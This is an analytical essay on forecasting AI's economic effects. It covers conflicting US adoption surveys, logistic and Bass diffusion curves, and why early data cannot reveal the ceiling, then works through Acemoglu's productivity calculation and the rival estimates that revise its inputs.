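*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* itself describes opinion in 2026 as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates coming mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail. Crox's 2030, Hobbhahn's 2036 and Davidson's original 2043 all fall within that range, so comparing them with current opinion cannot show which is right.

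Crox's scenarios can be tested before AGI arrives because they include intermediate steps. In the central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and more than 80% during 2028. Without a way to measure this share, forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive can also disagree about whether AI has reached each step. The aggressive scenario is easier to judge because it has AI automating every task by the end of 2026, and in October 2026 AI is nowhere near doing so.

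## How well can the adoption of AI be forecast?

Statistical agencies and economists survey firms and workers about AI several times a year, but their estimates of adoption in the United States in late 2025 range from 18% to 78%. The surveys define use differently and question different people, so nobody can score a forecast of "AI adoption" unless the forecaster names the survey question.

### A change of wording

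The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey produces new results every two weeks from about 20,000 responses. From September 2023, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. That month, 3.7% of firms said yes, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), a Census Bureau working paper. By September 2025 the share was 10%, according to EIG, a US policy research group. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers tasks such as writing marketing material or sorting tax records, and the share rose to 17.3%. It reached 22% at the end of July 2026, according to Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

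If these four numbers are plotted as one line, adoption jumps by nearly three-quarters in two months, almost entirely because the question changed. The jump also distorts any growth rate fitted across it. On the joined series, the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) double every year. They grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year under the old question alone, and have so far grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year under the new one. Five more years of doubling odds would take adoption from 22% to 90%, whereas growth by a factor of 1.5 a year would take it to about 68%.

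Multiplying the old series by 1.73 to match the new one works badly for individual industries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compared the two questions by industry and found that the new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. It is safer to measure growth only within each series, even though the new one is still short.

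### Access, use and hours

Workers with access to AI may not use it, and even those who use it every week may not use it for much. Surveys now cover access, use and extent of use. The last row of the table comes from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and the others from Allen.

| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |
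| Workers who use generative AI for their job at all | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who used it at least once in the past week | November 2025 | 35% |
| Workers who used it daily in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| Work hours in which generative AI assists | spring 2026 | 6.3% |

The 78% comes from a survey of executives, and Allen treats it as an upper bound on access because it counts every employee of a firm that uses AI anywhere. He thinks this weighting by employment explains much of the gap between the 78% and the Census Bureau's 18%. Companies with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of US firms, but they employ 56% of workers and use AI the most.

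*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's survey answers by employment and gets 32%. Weighting therefore closes only 14 percentage points of the 60-point gap, so most of it must have other causes. The surveys also differ in their wording, in which firms they sample and in who answers. Allen adds that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

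The choice of respondents can matter even more. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of small businesses used AI in August 2026, about four times the Census Bureau's figure for all firms. All the respondents had been through the bank's own programme for entrepreneurs. Only 18% of those using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

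Other surveys also find that most adopters make limited use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the share of service firms in its region using AI rose from 40% to more than 60% in a year, but that use tends to be concentrated among a small share of each firm's workers (Liberty Street Economics, 2026).

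Hours are the closest of these measures to what an impact model needs, because its formula multiplies a saving by the amount of work that people do with AI. In spring 2026, 39% of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week, yet it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours. If the weekly users work average hours, AI assists about 16% of their time. A modeller who put 39% into the formula as the share of work done with AI would be too high by a factor of six. (All the figures for hours depend on what workers remember and choose to report.)

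### Two S-shaped curves

The simplest S-shaped curve for adoption is the *logistic curve*:

**A(t) = L ÷ (1 + B × e^(−kt))**

Here A is the share that has adopted after *t* years, L is the ceiling that adoption approaches, *k* sets the speed, and B fixes the starting point. The ratio of adopters to those who will adopt later, A ÷ (L − A), grows by the same factor each year. If the ceiling is 100%, this ratio is the odds of adoption. Adoption grows fastest, in percentage points, when it reaches half the ceiling.

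The *Bass model*, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, gives two reasons for adopting. Some people adopt on their own initiative and others because they see people around them doing so:

**new adoption per year = (p + q × A ÷ L) × (L − A)**

The innovation rate *p* drives adoption from the start, while the imitation rate *q* matters more as more firms adopt. Suppose the ceiling is 60% of firms, *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.5. At launch, adoption grows by 0.01 × 60, or 0.6 percentage points a year. Once 20% of firms have adopted, it grows by (0.01 + 0.5 × 20 ÷ 60) × 40, or about 7 points a year. Growth is fastest after ln(*q* ÷ *p*) ÷ (*p* + *q*), or about 7.7 years, when adoption is just under half the ceiling. If *p* is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve.

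*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) reviews models of this type, including versions that add prices, successive product generations and random shocks. It also discusses simulations that start from individual adopters instead of one equation for the whole market. These versions can describe more, but estimating each extra parameter requires data.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

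While adoption is far below the ceiling, L − A hardly changes, so A grows by nearly the same factor each year and the curve looks exponential whatever L is. The Census Bureau's old question shows how little its readings reveal. Take the 3.7% of September 2023 and the 10% of September 2025, and draw one logistic curve through them with a ceiling of 25% of firms and another with a ceiling of 90%:

| September of | Ceiling of 25% | Ceiling of 90% |
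|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2024 | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2025 | 10% | 10% |
| 2026 | 14% | 16% |
| 2027 | 18% | 24% |
| 2030 | 24% | 58% |

In September of 2024, the only year between the two readings, the curves are 0.2 points apart, but five years after the last reading, one forecast is well over twice the other.

A third reading does not show which curve is right. Allen's growth figures imply that adoption in September 2024 was about 5.7%, which is below both curves. Any logistic curve through the other two readings would put adoption that month at 6.1% or more, since exponential growth with no ceiling would give 6.1%. Taken literally, the three readings imply that adoption can grow without limit, which is impossible for a share. Sampling error and a slow year were enough to hide any evidence of the ceiling in the data. Later readings would have distinguished the curves, but the bureau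 changed its question two months after the last of the three.

Outside information narrows the range of plausible ceilings a little. Under the new survey question, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services already use AI. A ceiling of 25% is therefore far too low for firms like these. It is harder to rule out for all firms, because 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, and adoption among firms that small may be different.

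Forecasters of older technologies had the same difficulty. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, reports that the classic Bass model needs data up to the peak in sales before its estimates are stable, and that forecasters no longer need the model by then. For a product that people buy once, sales peak when adoption is growing fastest. Before that point, a good fit to past data is weak evidence about where adoption will stop.

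The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, counted 29 models that the literature considered suitable and sorted them into three classes by when growth is fastest. The logistic curve grows fastest halfway to the ceiling. The Gompertz curve, a common alternative, grows fastest at 37% of the ceiling and slows down more gradually. Even with the same two Census readings and the same 90% ceiling, the Gompertz curve gives adoption by 38% of firms in 2030, compared with 58% for the logistic.

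Meade's slides on telecommunications describe pooling data from several countries when records are short, as with digital mobile phones in the 1990s, and letting the ceiling on adoption vary with outside conditions. Using either method for AI requires a judgement about what AI resembles. A varying ceiling is realistic for AI, because a better model can be useful to firms that had no use for the last one, but the forecaster then also has to forecast how the models will improve.

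One measure of AI adoption has risen far enough to give some evidence of where it will level off. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose, at work or at home. That share rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. A logistic curve through those two readings with a ceiling of 70% is 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points above all six readings between them. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve misses by at most 1.6 points. This favours a high ceiling, though not strongly, given the size of survey errors. The measure uses the loosest definition of use, so its ceiling is little guide to the number of work hours that AI will eventually assist.

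### Forecasts that have met their dates

The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. In early 2024, when 5.4% of firms were using it, their answers implied that about 6.6% would be using it by early autumn. Adoption reached about 5.7%, a quarter of the expected rise. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, found that from 2023 to 2026 adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. In late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Adoption in finance and professional services still exceeded firms' expectations.

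Highfill and Samuels interpret this as a learning curve, but say they need a longer record to confirm it. *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, where both work, adds that businesses predicted their future use within 2 percentage points on average. A forecaster who always assumed no change would have been about as accurate for the country as a whole, because adoption rose by only about 1.6 points every six months under the old question. Firms surveyed in July 2026 expected adoption to rise by another 3 points within six months, to about 25%, which will be the next test of their accuracy.

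AI companies have both overestimated and underestimated their own growth. ChatGPT approached one billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had planned. Anthropic planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but by Dario Amodei's account its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in early 2026. Annualising makes this error look larger than it was. Demand growing 80-fold a year triples in a quarter, while demand growing tenfold a year reaches 1.8 times its starting level. After three months, demand was therefore about 1.7 times what the plan implied, assuming steady growth. That is still a serious shortfall for a company that has to order its chips well ahead. Neither case cleanly tests forecasts of overall adoption, because customers can move from one developer to another without changing the total.

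Experts outside the companies have forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, surveys a standing panel of experts on AI. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on a prediction market, quotes the panel's forecasts, made before November 2025, that generative AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. According to the FRED Blog, the share measured by Bick and colleagues' tracker rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% by spring 2026. A straight line between those readings gives about 5% in mid-2025, so the panel's first forecast was probably slightly low, while its 2027 forecast is close to the present trend. This comparison depends on how Bick and colleagues measure hours, and in earlier work they could only place the share for late 2024 between 1% and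 5%.

The panel's single figures don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. One expert's forecast would therefore give too narrow a range, even if it accurately reflected that expert's uncertainty. The small prediction market on the 2030 question had a wider spread than a figure of 18% suggests. It put a 15% chance on less than a tenth of work hours and about a 20% chance on more than half, which is above its highest listed band.

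Some forecasts fail because the forecaster mistakes a few poor data points for a trend. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* argued from data up to autumn 2025 that business adoption was levelling off. In one of its sources, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September, which would mean that a fifth of users had stopped within three months. In another, the tracker by Bick and colleagues, daily use at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% in the year to August 2025. Allen used the same tracker's figures from three months later, which put daily use at 12%, up 2.9 points in a year. The level had barely changed since August, but the yearly growth was much higher because Allen measured it from November 2024, when daily use was unusually low.

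Later data contradicted the article. Weekly use at work and the share of firms using AI both rose in the first half of 2026, and the odds that a firm uses AI kept growing at nearly their earlier rate. But the article was right to look beyond the headline adoption share to how often people use AI, which is the main point in the dispute over how fast AI is spreading.

### Slow or fast?

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper divides the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Early adopters try the product, for instance by building simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations change how they work to make use of it. The paper stresses the large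 gap between models and products, and argues that a model's test results do not show whether products built on it are useful.

Each stage has its own timescale, so rapid progress in the first does not necessarily speed up the last. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as predicting that the transformative effects on the economy and society will come slowly, which they regard as the median outcome. If they are right, a forecaster who derives adoption dates from model capabilities will set them too early, even if the capability forecast is perfect.

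Survey data on how deeply firms use AI fit this account. Most firms that use AI apply it to few functions, and Tran reports a Census survey from February 2026 in which about half of these firms appeared not to use it for any of the tasks listed. Few firms seem to have reached the adaptation stage. South Dakota's labour secretary told Tran that very few of the businesses she asks have built AI into their workflows. By the end of July, the state had received 40 applications for its AI training grants, most for basic AI literacy.

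The evidence for unusually fast diffusion comes mainly from counts of users. Bick, Blandin and Deming compared generative AI with earlier technologies, measuring each from the launch of its first mass-market product. They found that overall use of generative AI had spread faster than use of the personal computer or the internet. At work, it had spread only as fast as the PC, and by late 2024 only 9% of employed people were using it every workday. In 2026, the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* repeated the comparison with 1980s PCs.

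These comparisons depend on the chosen start date and on what counts as use. Starting with the first mass-market product leaves out the years in which researchers developed the method, which Narayanan counts as the first stage. A household in the 1980s also had to buy an expensive machine to count as a user, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot in a minute. A new PC owner had probably made a larger commitment than a new chatbot user, so equal shares of users may represent very different amounts of use. However, low barriers to adoption are also a reason for AI to spread quickly, so a forecaster who adjusted for them would remove part of what makes AI different.

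Both sides can accept that about 60% of working-age Americans use generative AI and that it assists about 6% of work hours. They disagree about how quickly the share of work hours will grow. In some occupations, the number of users has little room to grow. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI, along with about 80% of programmers and chief executives. It also finds that people in these occupations use AI for different parts of their jobs. Most further growth in these occupations has to come from each person using AI for more of their work, which is the slow stage in Narayanan's account.

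Between the third quarter of 2024 and spring 2026, the share of employed people using generative AI for work each week rose by 39%, and the share of work hours that it assists rose by 54%. The faster growth in hours slightly favors forecasts of fast adoption, but the same figures support very different forecasts. If the share of hours keeps rising by about 1.3 percentage points a year, it will reach 7.6% in the middle of 2027 and 11% in the middle of 2030. If it keeps growing by 28% a year, it will reach 8.1% and 17%. A survey of this kind can't reliably detect a difference of half a point in 2027, so the dispute over the pace of adoption will probably continue for several years.

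## How do adoption estimates become forecasts of productivity?

Surveys of AI use count workers, firms or hours. To turn such a count into a growth forecast, an economist must also estimate how much of the economy's work AI affects and how much cheaper it makes that work. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* is the clearest example, because every factor in its forecast is a published number that readers can check and replace.

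### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu starts from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks a large language model could speed up substantially. Those tasks account for 19.9% of GDP. He assumes that firms will find AI profitable for 23% of them within ten years, so AI affects about 4.6% of the economy's tasks. On those tasks, costs fall by an average of 14.4%:

**19.9% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% more total factor productivity after ten years**

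The 14.4% cost saving comes from two studies of people at work. One found a 40% gain on professional writing tasks and the other a 14% gain in customer service, which average 27%. AI reduces only the labour cost of a task, so Acemoglu multiplies the 27% by labour's share of the cost, which is a little over half. The first version of Acemoglu's paper, from April 2024, gave 0.71% instead of 0.66%. A labour share of 0.57 raises the cost saving to 15.4% and reproduces the 0.71%.

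The 27% slightly overstates the saving. Customer service staff who answer 114 queries in the time they used to need for 100 have cut the time per query by 12%, not 14%. The error is small here, but it grows with the productivity gain. If productivity rises by 100%, so that output per hour doubles, the time per unit falls by only 50%.

Acemoglu's 0.66% is the productivity gain for the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP rises by more, because firms invest more when capital becomes more productive. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

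He also made a lower estimate, because both studies covered tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. When he assumed smaller savings on those tasks, the first version's estimate fell from 0.71% to 0.55%. This change is modest compared with the changes other economists get by replacing his exposure estimate or his 23% figure.

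### What Hulten's theorem allows

Hulten's theorem gives the effect of many small improvements on the whole economy:

**% change in total factor productivity ≈ sum over activities of (spending on the activity ÷ GDP) × (% change in its productivity)**

The theorem holds because, in an efficient economy, labour and capital are already where they produce the most value. If one activity becomes slightly cheaper, moving them afterwards adds almost nothing to the direct saving. An economist can therefore ignore the reallocation and count only the saving, weighted by spending.

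This requires prices to reflect costs. If a few firms use market power to charge far more than their costs, labour and capital are not in their best use, and moving them can increase or reduce the gain. The set of activities also has to stay the same, since a task that does not yet exist has no spending to use as a weight.

The theorem also requires the changes to be small, because large ones alter the spending shares. Acemoglu's changes are small enough. If the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, making 4.6% of them 14.4% cheaper raises productivity by 0.66%. If firms instead do more of the cheaper tasks and keep spending the same share of their budget on them, the gain is 0.71%. But if AI made a tenth of all tasks 99% cheaper, productivity would rise by 11% in the first case and 58% in the second, while multiplying the share of tasks by the cost reduction would give 9.9%.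 The theorem therefore suits forecasts of modest gains much better than forecasts of transformative AI.

### Where the 23% comes from

The 23% comes from a study of *computer vision*, software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses, such as checking trays for missing items or examining medical scans. For each task and size of firm, they asked whether a system as accurate as the worker would cost less than the worker.

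The labour cost of a task is pay and benefits multiplied by the number of workers and by the share of the job that the task makes up. The system's cost includes engineering, training data, computing and regular retraining. Both costs are five-year totals, with later years discounted by 5% a year.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. That time costs $14,400 a year in wages, or around $95,000 over five years with benefits and discounting. They estimate that the engineering for a system to do the checking would cost $1,765,000 initially and $242,840 a year for maintenance, or about $2.9 million over the same period. The bakery would need about 150 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering alone.

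Large firms spread that cost over more workers, so automation saves money in some of them. Across all firms, the researchers found that the vision tasks worth automating account for 23% of the pay that goes to vision tasks. Since vision tasks account for only 1.6% of all pay in US businesses, those worth automating account for 0.4% of it.

Acemoglu applied a result about computer vision from Svanberg and colleagues to every task exposed to language models. They thought their economic reasoning would also apply to language models, but expected some differences. Language models generalise better from one setting to another, and firms often already have the text needed to adapt them. Both differences lower the cost of a system and so raise the share of tasks worth automating.

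The result also reflected costs at the time of the study, while Acemoglu needed a share for the next ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, object that keeping the share at 23% assumes that costs won't fall for a decade.

Acemoglu's product also combines the adoption rate of one kind of AI use with the labour saving from another, which introduces two errors that push the result in opposite directions. Svanberg and colleagues priced systems that replace a worker on a task, but the 27% saving comes from studies in which AI helped workers who kept the task. Giving an employee a chatbot takes far less engineering than replacing the employee's judgement, so assistance is probably cost-effective in many more cases. Full replacement, however, would save much more than 27% of the labour.

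### How falling costs change the share

Svanberg and colleagues simulated how the 23% share of vision work that is cost-effective to automate would grow if the total cost of a system fell by a fixed percentage each year. The share would reach half by 2026 if costs fell 50% a year, but would still be under half in 2042 if they fell 10% a year. These results are consistent because four years of halving cut the cost to a sixteenth, which takes 26 years at 10% a year.

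Aghion and Bunel used these simulations to replace Acemoglu's 23%. They estimate that AI will be profitable for about 50% of exposed tasks within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and for about 80% if costs halve every year. The table shows the results of putting those shares into Acemoglu's formula with his other factors unchanged.

| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | Assumption behind it | Productivity gain after ten years |
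|---|---|---|
| 23% | each firm pays for its own system, at the costs of the study | 0.66% |
| 50% | system costs fall by about 22% a year | 1.4% |
| 80% | system costs halve every year | 2.3% |
| 88% | one system per task serves the whole economy, with no fall in costs | 2.5% |
| 100% | the highest possible value | 2.9% |

The step from 22% to 50% is flawed because the 22% is an estimate of how fast the price of computing falls, while the simulation uses the fall in the cost of the whole system, most of which is engineering and data. In the study's model, computing to do the work of one full-time employee costs only about $800 a year. When Svanberg and colleagues varied the price of computing from $0.10 to $1 an hour, the share of pay worth automating hardly changed. Even in a "bare-bones" case with free data and computing and a small engineering team, the share rose only to 49%. Cheaper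 computing alone therefore cannot produce Aghion and Bunel's 50%, and engineering would also have to become much cheaper.

The 80% figure has weaker support. Aghion and Bunel justify the halving of costs with data showing that the computing power of large language models doubled every nine to ten months. But a training run can use twice as much computation because the developer spent twice as much, not because computation became cheaper. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the doubling need not halve costs, but still use 80% as the top of their range.

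Sharing a system among firms matters more for the cost of automation than cheaper chips do. If a single system could do a task for every firm in the country, automating 88% of vision work would already be cost-effective. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon, because a vendor would have to persuade thousands of firms to adopt its system, and many would not share the necessary data. Language models may be closer to this level of sharing, since millions of customers already use the same model.

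The group's newer work makes the contrast even sharper. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, allow a firm to automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. If each firm has its own system, they find that AI would replace 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. If one system serves the whole economy, it would replace 99.6%, nearly all through full automation. Even sharing within narrowly defined industries gives 96.7%. (These figures already allow for how much of each task AI takes over, so multiplying them by Acemoglu's 27% would count the partial use twice.)

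Raising the share while keeping the average saving at 14.4% also exaggerates the gain. A firm switches to AI when the system becomes as cheap as the worker, so at first it saves nothing. Jones and Tonetti find that the switch itself adds no productivity growth and that the gain comes afterwards, as the machine continues to improve. Many of the tasks that become profitable in year eight or nine would still save little in year ten, so 1.4% and 2.3% are probably too high for those shares.

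### Why other estimates differ

Aghion and Bunel's own central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. They keep his formula and a labour share of 0.57, but change the other three factors:

**60% × 50% × 40% × 0.57 ≈ 6.8% over ten years**

On a log scale, the higher exposure accounts for nearly half of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate, the higher profitable share for about a third, and the larger saving for the rest. Even if AI were profitable for every exposed task, Acemoglu's other inputs would give less than 0.3 percentage points a year. Most of the disagreement therefore has little to do with how fast firms will adopt AI.

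The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated exposure by the abilities a job requires instead of by individual tasks. It is not a share of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that the exposed share of GDP is similar as long as exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few industries. That condition is doubtful, because Filippucci and colleagues attribute the larger gains they project for some countries partly to specialisation in finance and information technology, which are highly exposed. A broad definition of exposure probably also includes many tasks where AI helps only a little. The 40% saving, by contrast, comes from studies of programming, writing and customer service, which are among the tasks that suit AI best.

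They reached 40% by adding a study that found a 56% gain among programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because it tested one narrow task. They also used the customer service gain after several months, about 25%, instead of the first month's 14%. The second change is easier to defend, since a ten-year forecast should allow people time to learn the tool.

Aghion and Bunel's estimates of AI's contribution to annual productivity growth range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points. The low end multiplies all the lowest inputs together, and the high end multiplies all the highest. They call 0.68 the "median", but it is the result of one preferred scenario, not the median of a probability distribution. The middle of the range on a log scale is about 0.3.

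The table compares these inputs with those behind other well-known estimates. Goldman Sachs published its forecast in 2023. The Penn Wharton figure comes from Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), and the Anthropic range comes from adhikars11's *AI Economics* (2026).

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share of them where firms use AI | Saving on labour | Added growth, percentage points a year |
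|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 (total factor productivity) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 (total factor productivity) |
| OECD, *Miracle or Myth?* | set for each industry | several scenarios | from studies of workers | 0.25 to 0.6 (total factor productivity) |
| OECD, Filippucci and colleagues | set for each country's industries | three scenarios | from studies of workers | 0.4 to 1.3 (labour productivity, US and UK) |
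| Penn Wharton Budget Model | task-based | gradual, conservative | not given in the chart | 0.1 to 0.2 at the peak |
| Goldman Sachs | about 25% | widespread | from studies of workers | about 1.5 (labour productivity) |
| Anthropic | from use of its Claude models | from use of its Claude models | from use of its Claude models | 0.7 to 1.8 |

The forecasts differ partly because some are for total factor productivity and others are for labour productivity. The OECD's range is 0.25 to 0.6 points for total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity, about one and a half times as high. By the same ratio, Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points for labour productivity would be about 1 point for total factor productivity. Goldman Sachs's estimate of exposure is close to Acemoglu's, so they disagree mainly over adoption and savings. The Goldman Sachs forecast also covers the ten years after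 adoption becomes widespread, without specifying when those years begin.

A later version of *Miracle or Myth?* raised the OECD's range for total factor productivity to 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract quoted in *奇跡か伝説か?* (himaginary, 2025). In the G7 study, several countries gain up to 50% less than the United States and Britain, because they have fewer highly exposed industries and the researchers assume these countries will adopt AI more slowly.

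The Penn Wharton model forecasts a cumulative productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035. At Acemoglu's average cost saving, AI would have to affect about 10% of the economy's tasks to produce that gain, more than double his figure of 4.6%. Apollo's chart is a convenient overview but not a safe source of inputs, because its row for Aghion and Bunel gives 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, far below the 0.68 in their paper.

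Anthropic's estimate is roughly 10 to 26 times Acemoglu's, although both use the same accounting. Data on actual use cover far more kinds of work than a few experiments do. But people choose to use Claude where they expect it to help, so the savings on those tasks are probably larger than on exposed tasks in general. Anthropic also sells the product whose benefits it is estimating.

Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate without task data. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through factories in the 1920s, and growth in the United States rose by 0.8 points during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual productivity growth. This method avoids multiplying uncertain factors, but it assumes that AI will match the most successful technologies of the last century, which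 is much of what a forecaster wants to find out. The timing is also uncertain, since the gains from electricity took about thirty years to appear.

### From use to output

One of Acemoglu's inputs already looks low. He expected AI to affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years, while surveys found that generative AI assisted 6.3% of US work hours by spring 2026. The two numbers measure different things, because an hour in which a chatbot answered one question can count as assisted. Still, if every assisted hour brought his average saving of 14.4%, the gain would already be about 0.9%, more than he forecast for the decade. The actual gain depends on how much more people produce when they use AI.

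Programming provides the most detailed evidence on that link. He and colleagues (2026) found that developers at one firm submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) as at baseline. A single firm's records can show the size of this increase precisely, but not whether other firms would see the same increase or whether customers get more out of the software. Developers may also be splitting their work into smaller changes.

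Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If the same programmers produced both increases in the same hours, labour per unit of code would fall by up to 64%, but labour per release would fall by only 23%. The 23% figure is close to Acemoglu's 27%, while a modeller who used 64% would more than double Acemoglu's estimate.

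Releases are closer to economic output than lines of code are, but a release can be a major new product or a minor correction. Downloads are a better sign of value to users, although people have limited time for new software and may take a while to find it. The comparison also leaves out any gains to programmers outside the study's data, such as those from internal tools that their companies never release.

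McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, covers a wider range of businesses. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. Yes-or-no answers can show whether managers connect AI with higher profits, but they don't measure the size of the effect, and a firm that answered yes a year ago may have gained much more since.

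Profits can also stay flat while productivity rises. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs by 5% and competition forces them to lower prices by as much, their customers receive the whole gain. Productivity rises, but no firm reports higher earnings. The McKinsey result is therefore weak evidence against a productivity gain and stronger evidence against the assumption that using AI more quickly raises firms' profits.

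National statistics would include gains that reach customers, but AI's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changes in the same year. The statistics also lag behind the technology. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated review of the evidence, aleximas considers it too early for coding agents such as Claude Code to appear in the figures.

### New tasks and faster research

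Many critics think Acemoglu's formula leaves out the most important effects. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* begins with the four ways he says AI could raise productivity. AI can take over more tasks, help people with the tasks they keep, improve at tasks that machines already do, or create new tasks for people. His 0.66% estimate covers only the first two.

Omitting improvement on already automated tasks is a serious problem if Jones and Tonetti are right that most of the gain from automation comes after machines take over a task. New tasks could matter as much over a longer period, since many people now work in jobs that did not exist a century ago.

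Acemoglu replies that nobody has identified the new tasks. "I don't think we know those yet," he told MIT, and he asked which applications would really change how people work. This explains why he has no number to put into the formula, but it doesn't justify leaving the channel out of the total, which treats the number as zero. He also warns that some new uses of AI may have negative social value, so they could raise measured GDP without making people better off.

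AI could also help people find new ideas faster, which Aghion and Bunel say would raise growth permanently. Their estimate of 0.68 points includes only the temporary rise in growth that ends once firms everywhere have adopted AI, so Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call it a lower bound in *Ignore the doomsayers*. But the estimate also leaves out the lack of competition among suppliers of data and computing power, which could reduce the gain, so the true figure could still be lower.

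Acemoglu accepts that AI could transform science but considers large effects unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel offer some support for caution about timing. For example, AI has proposed millions of possible new materials, but people still have to make and test them. But Acemoglu's forecast is very sensitive to this assumption. If faster research added 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, it would contribute about 1% over the decade, more than all the gains he counted.

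## What changes when cost and adoption depend on each other?

Acemoglu's formula takes the cost of using AI as given, and Cotra's model takes developers' budgets as given, but the cost and the budgets depend on each other. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing, which produces better AI. Cheaper AI can drive the same loop if lower prices lead customers to spend more in total.

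Because of this loop, separate forecasts tend to err in the same direction. A forecaster who underestimates next year's models will probably also underestimate sales, and therefore the budget for the training run after that. A simulation that draws adoption and willingness to spend independently will give too narrow a range of outcomes.

### Does a lower price bring in more money?

The *price elasticity* of demand measures how strongly use responds to price. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the price falls by a factor of *f*, then:

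**use rises by *f*^ε, and spending changes by *f*^(ε − 1)**

Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, and developers pass the whole saving on to customers while still spending the same share of their revenue on training.

| Elasticity | Use | Customers' total spending | Computation in the next training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
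| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |

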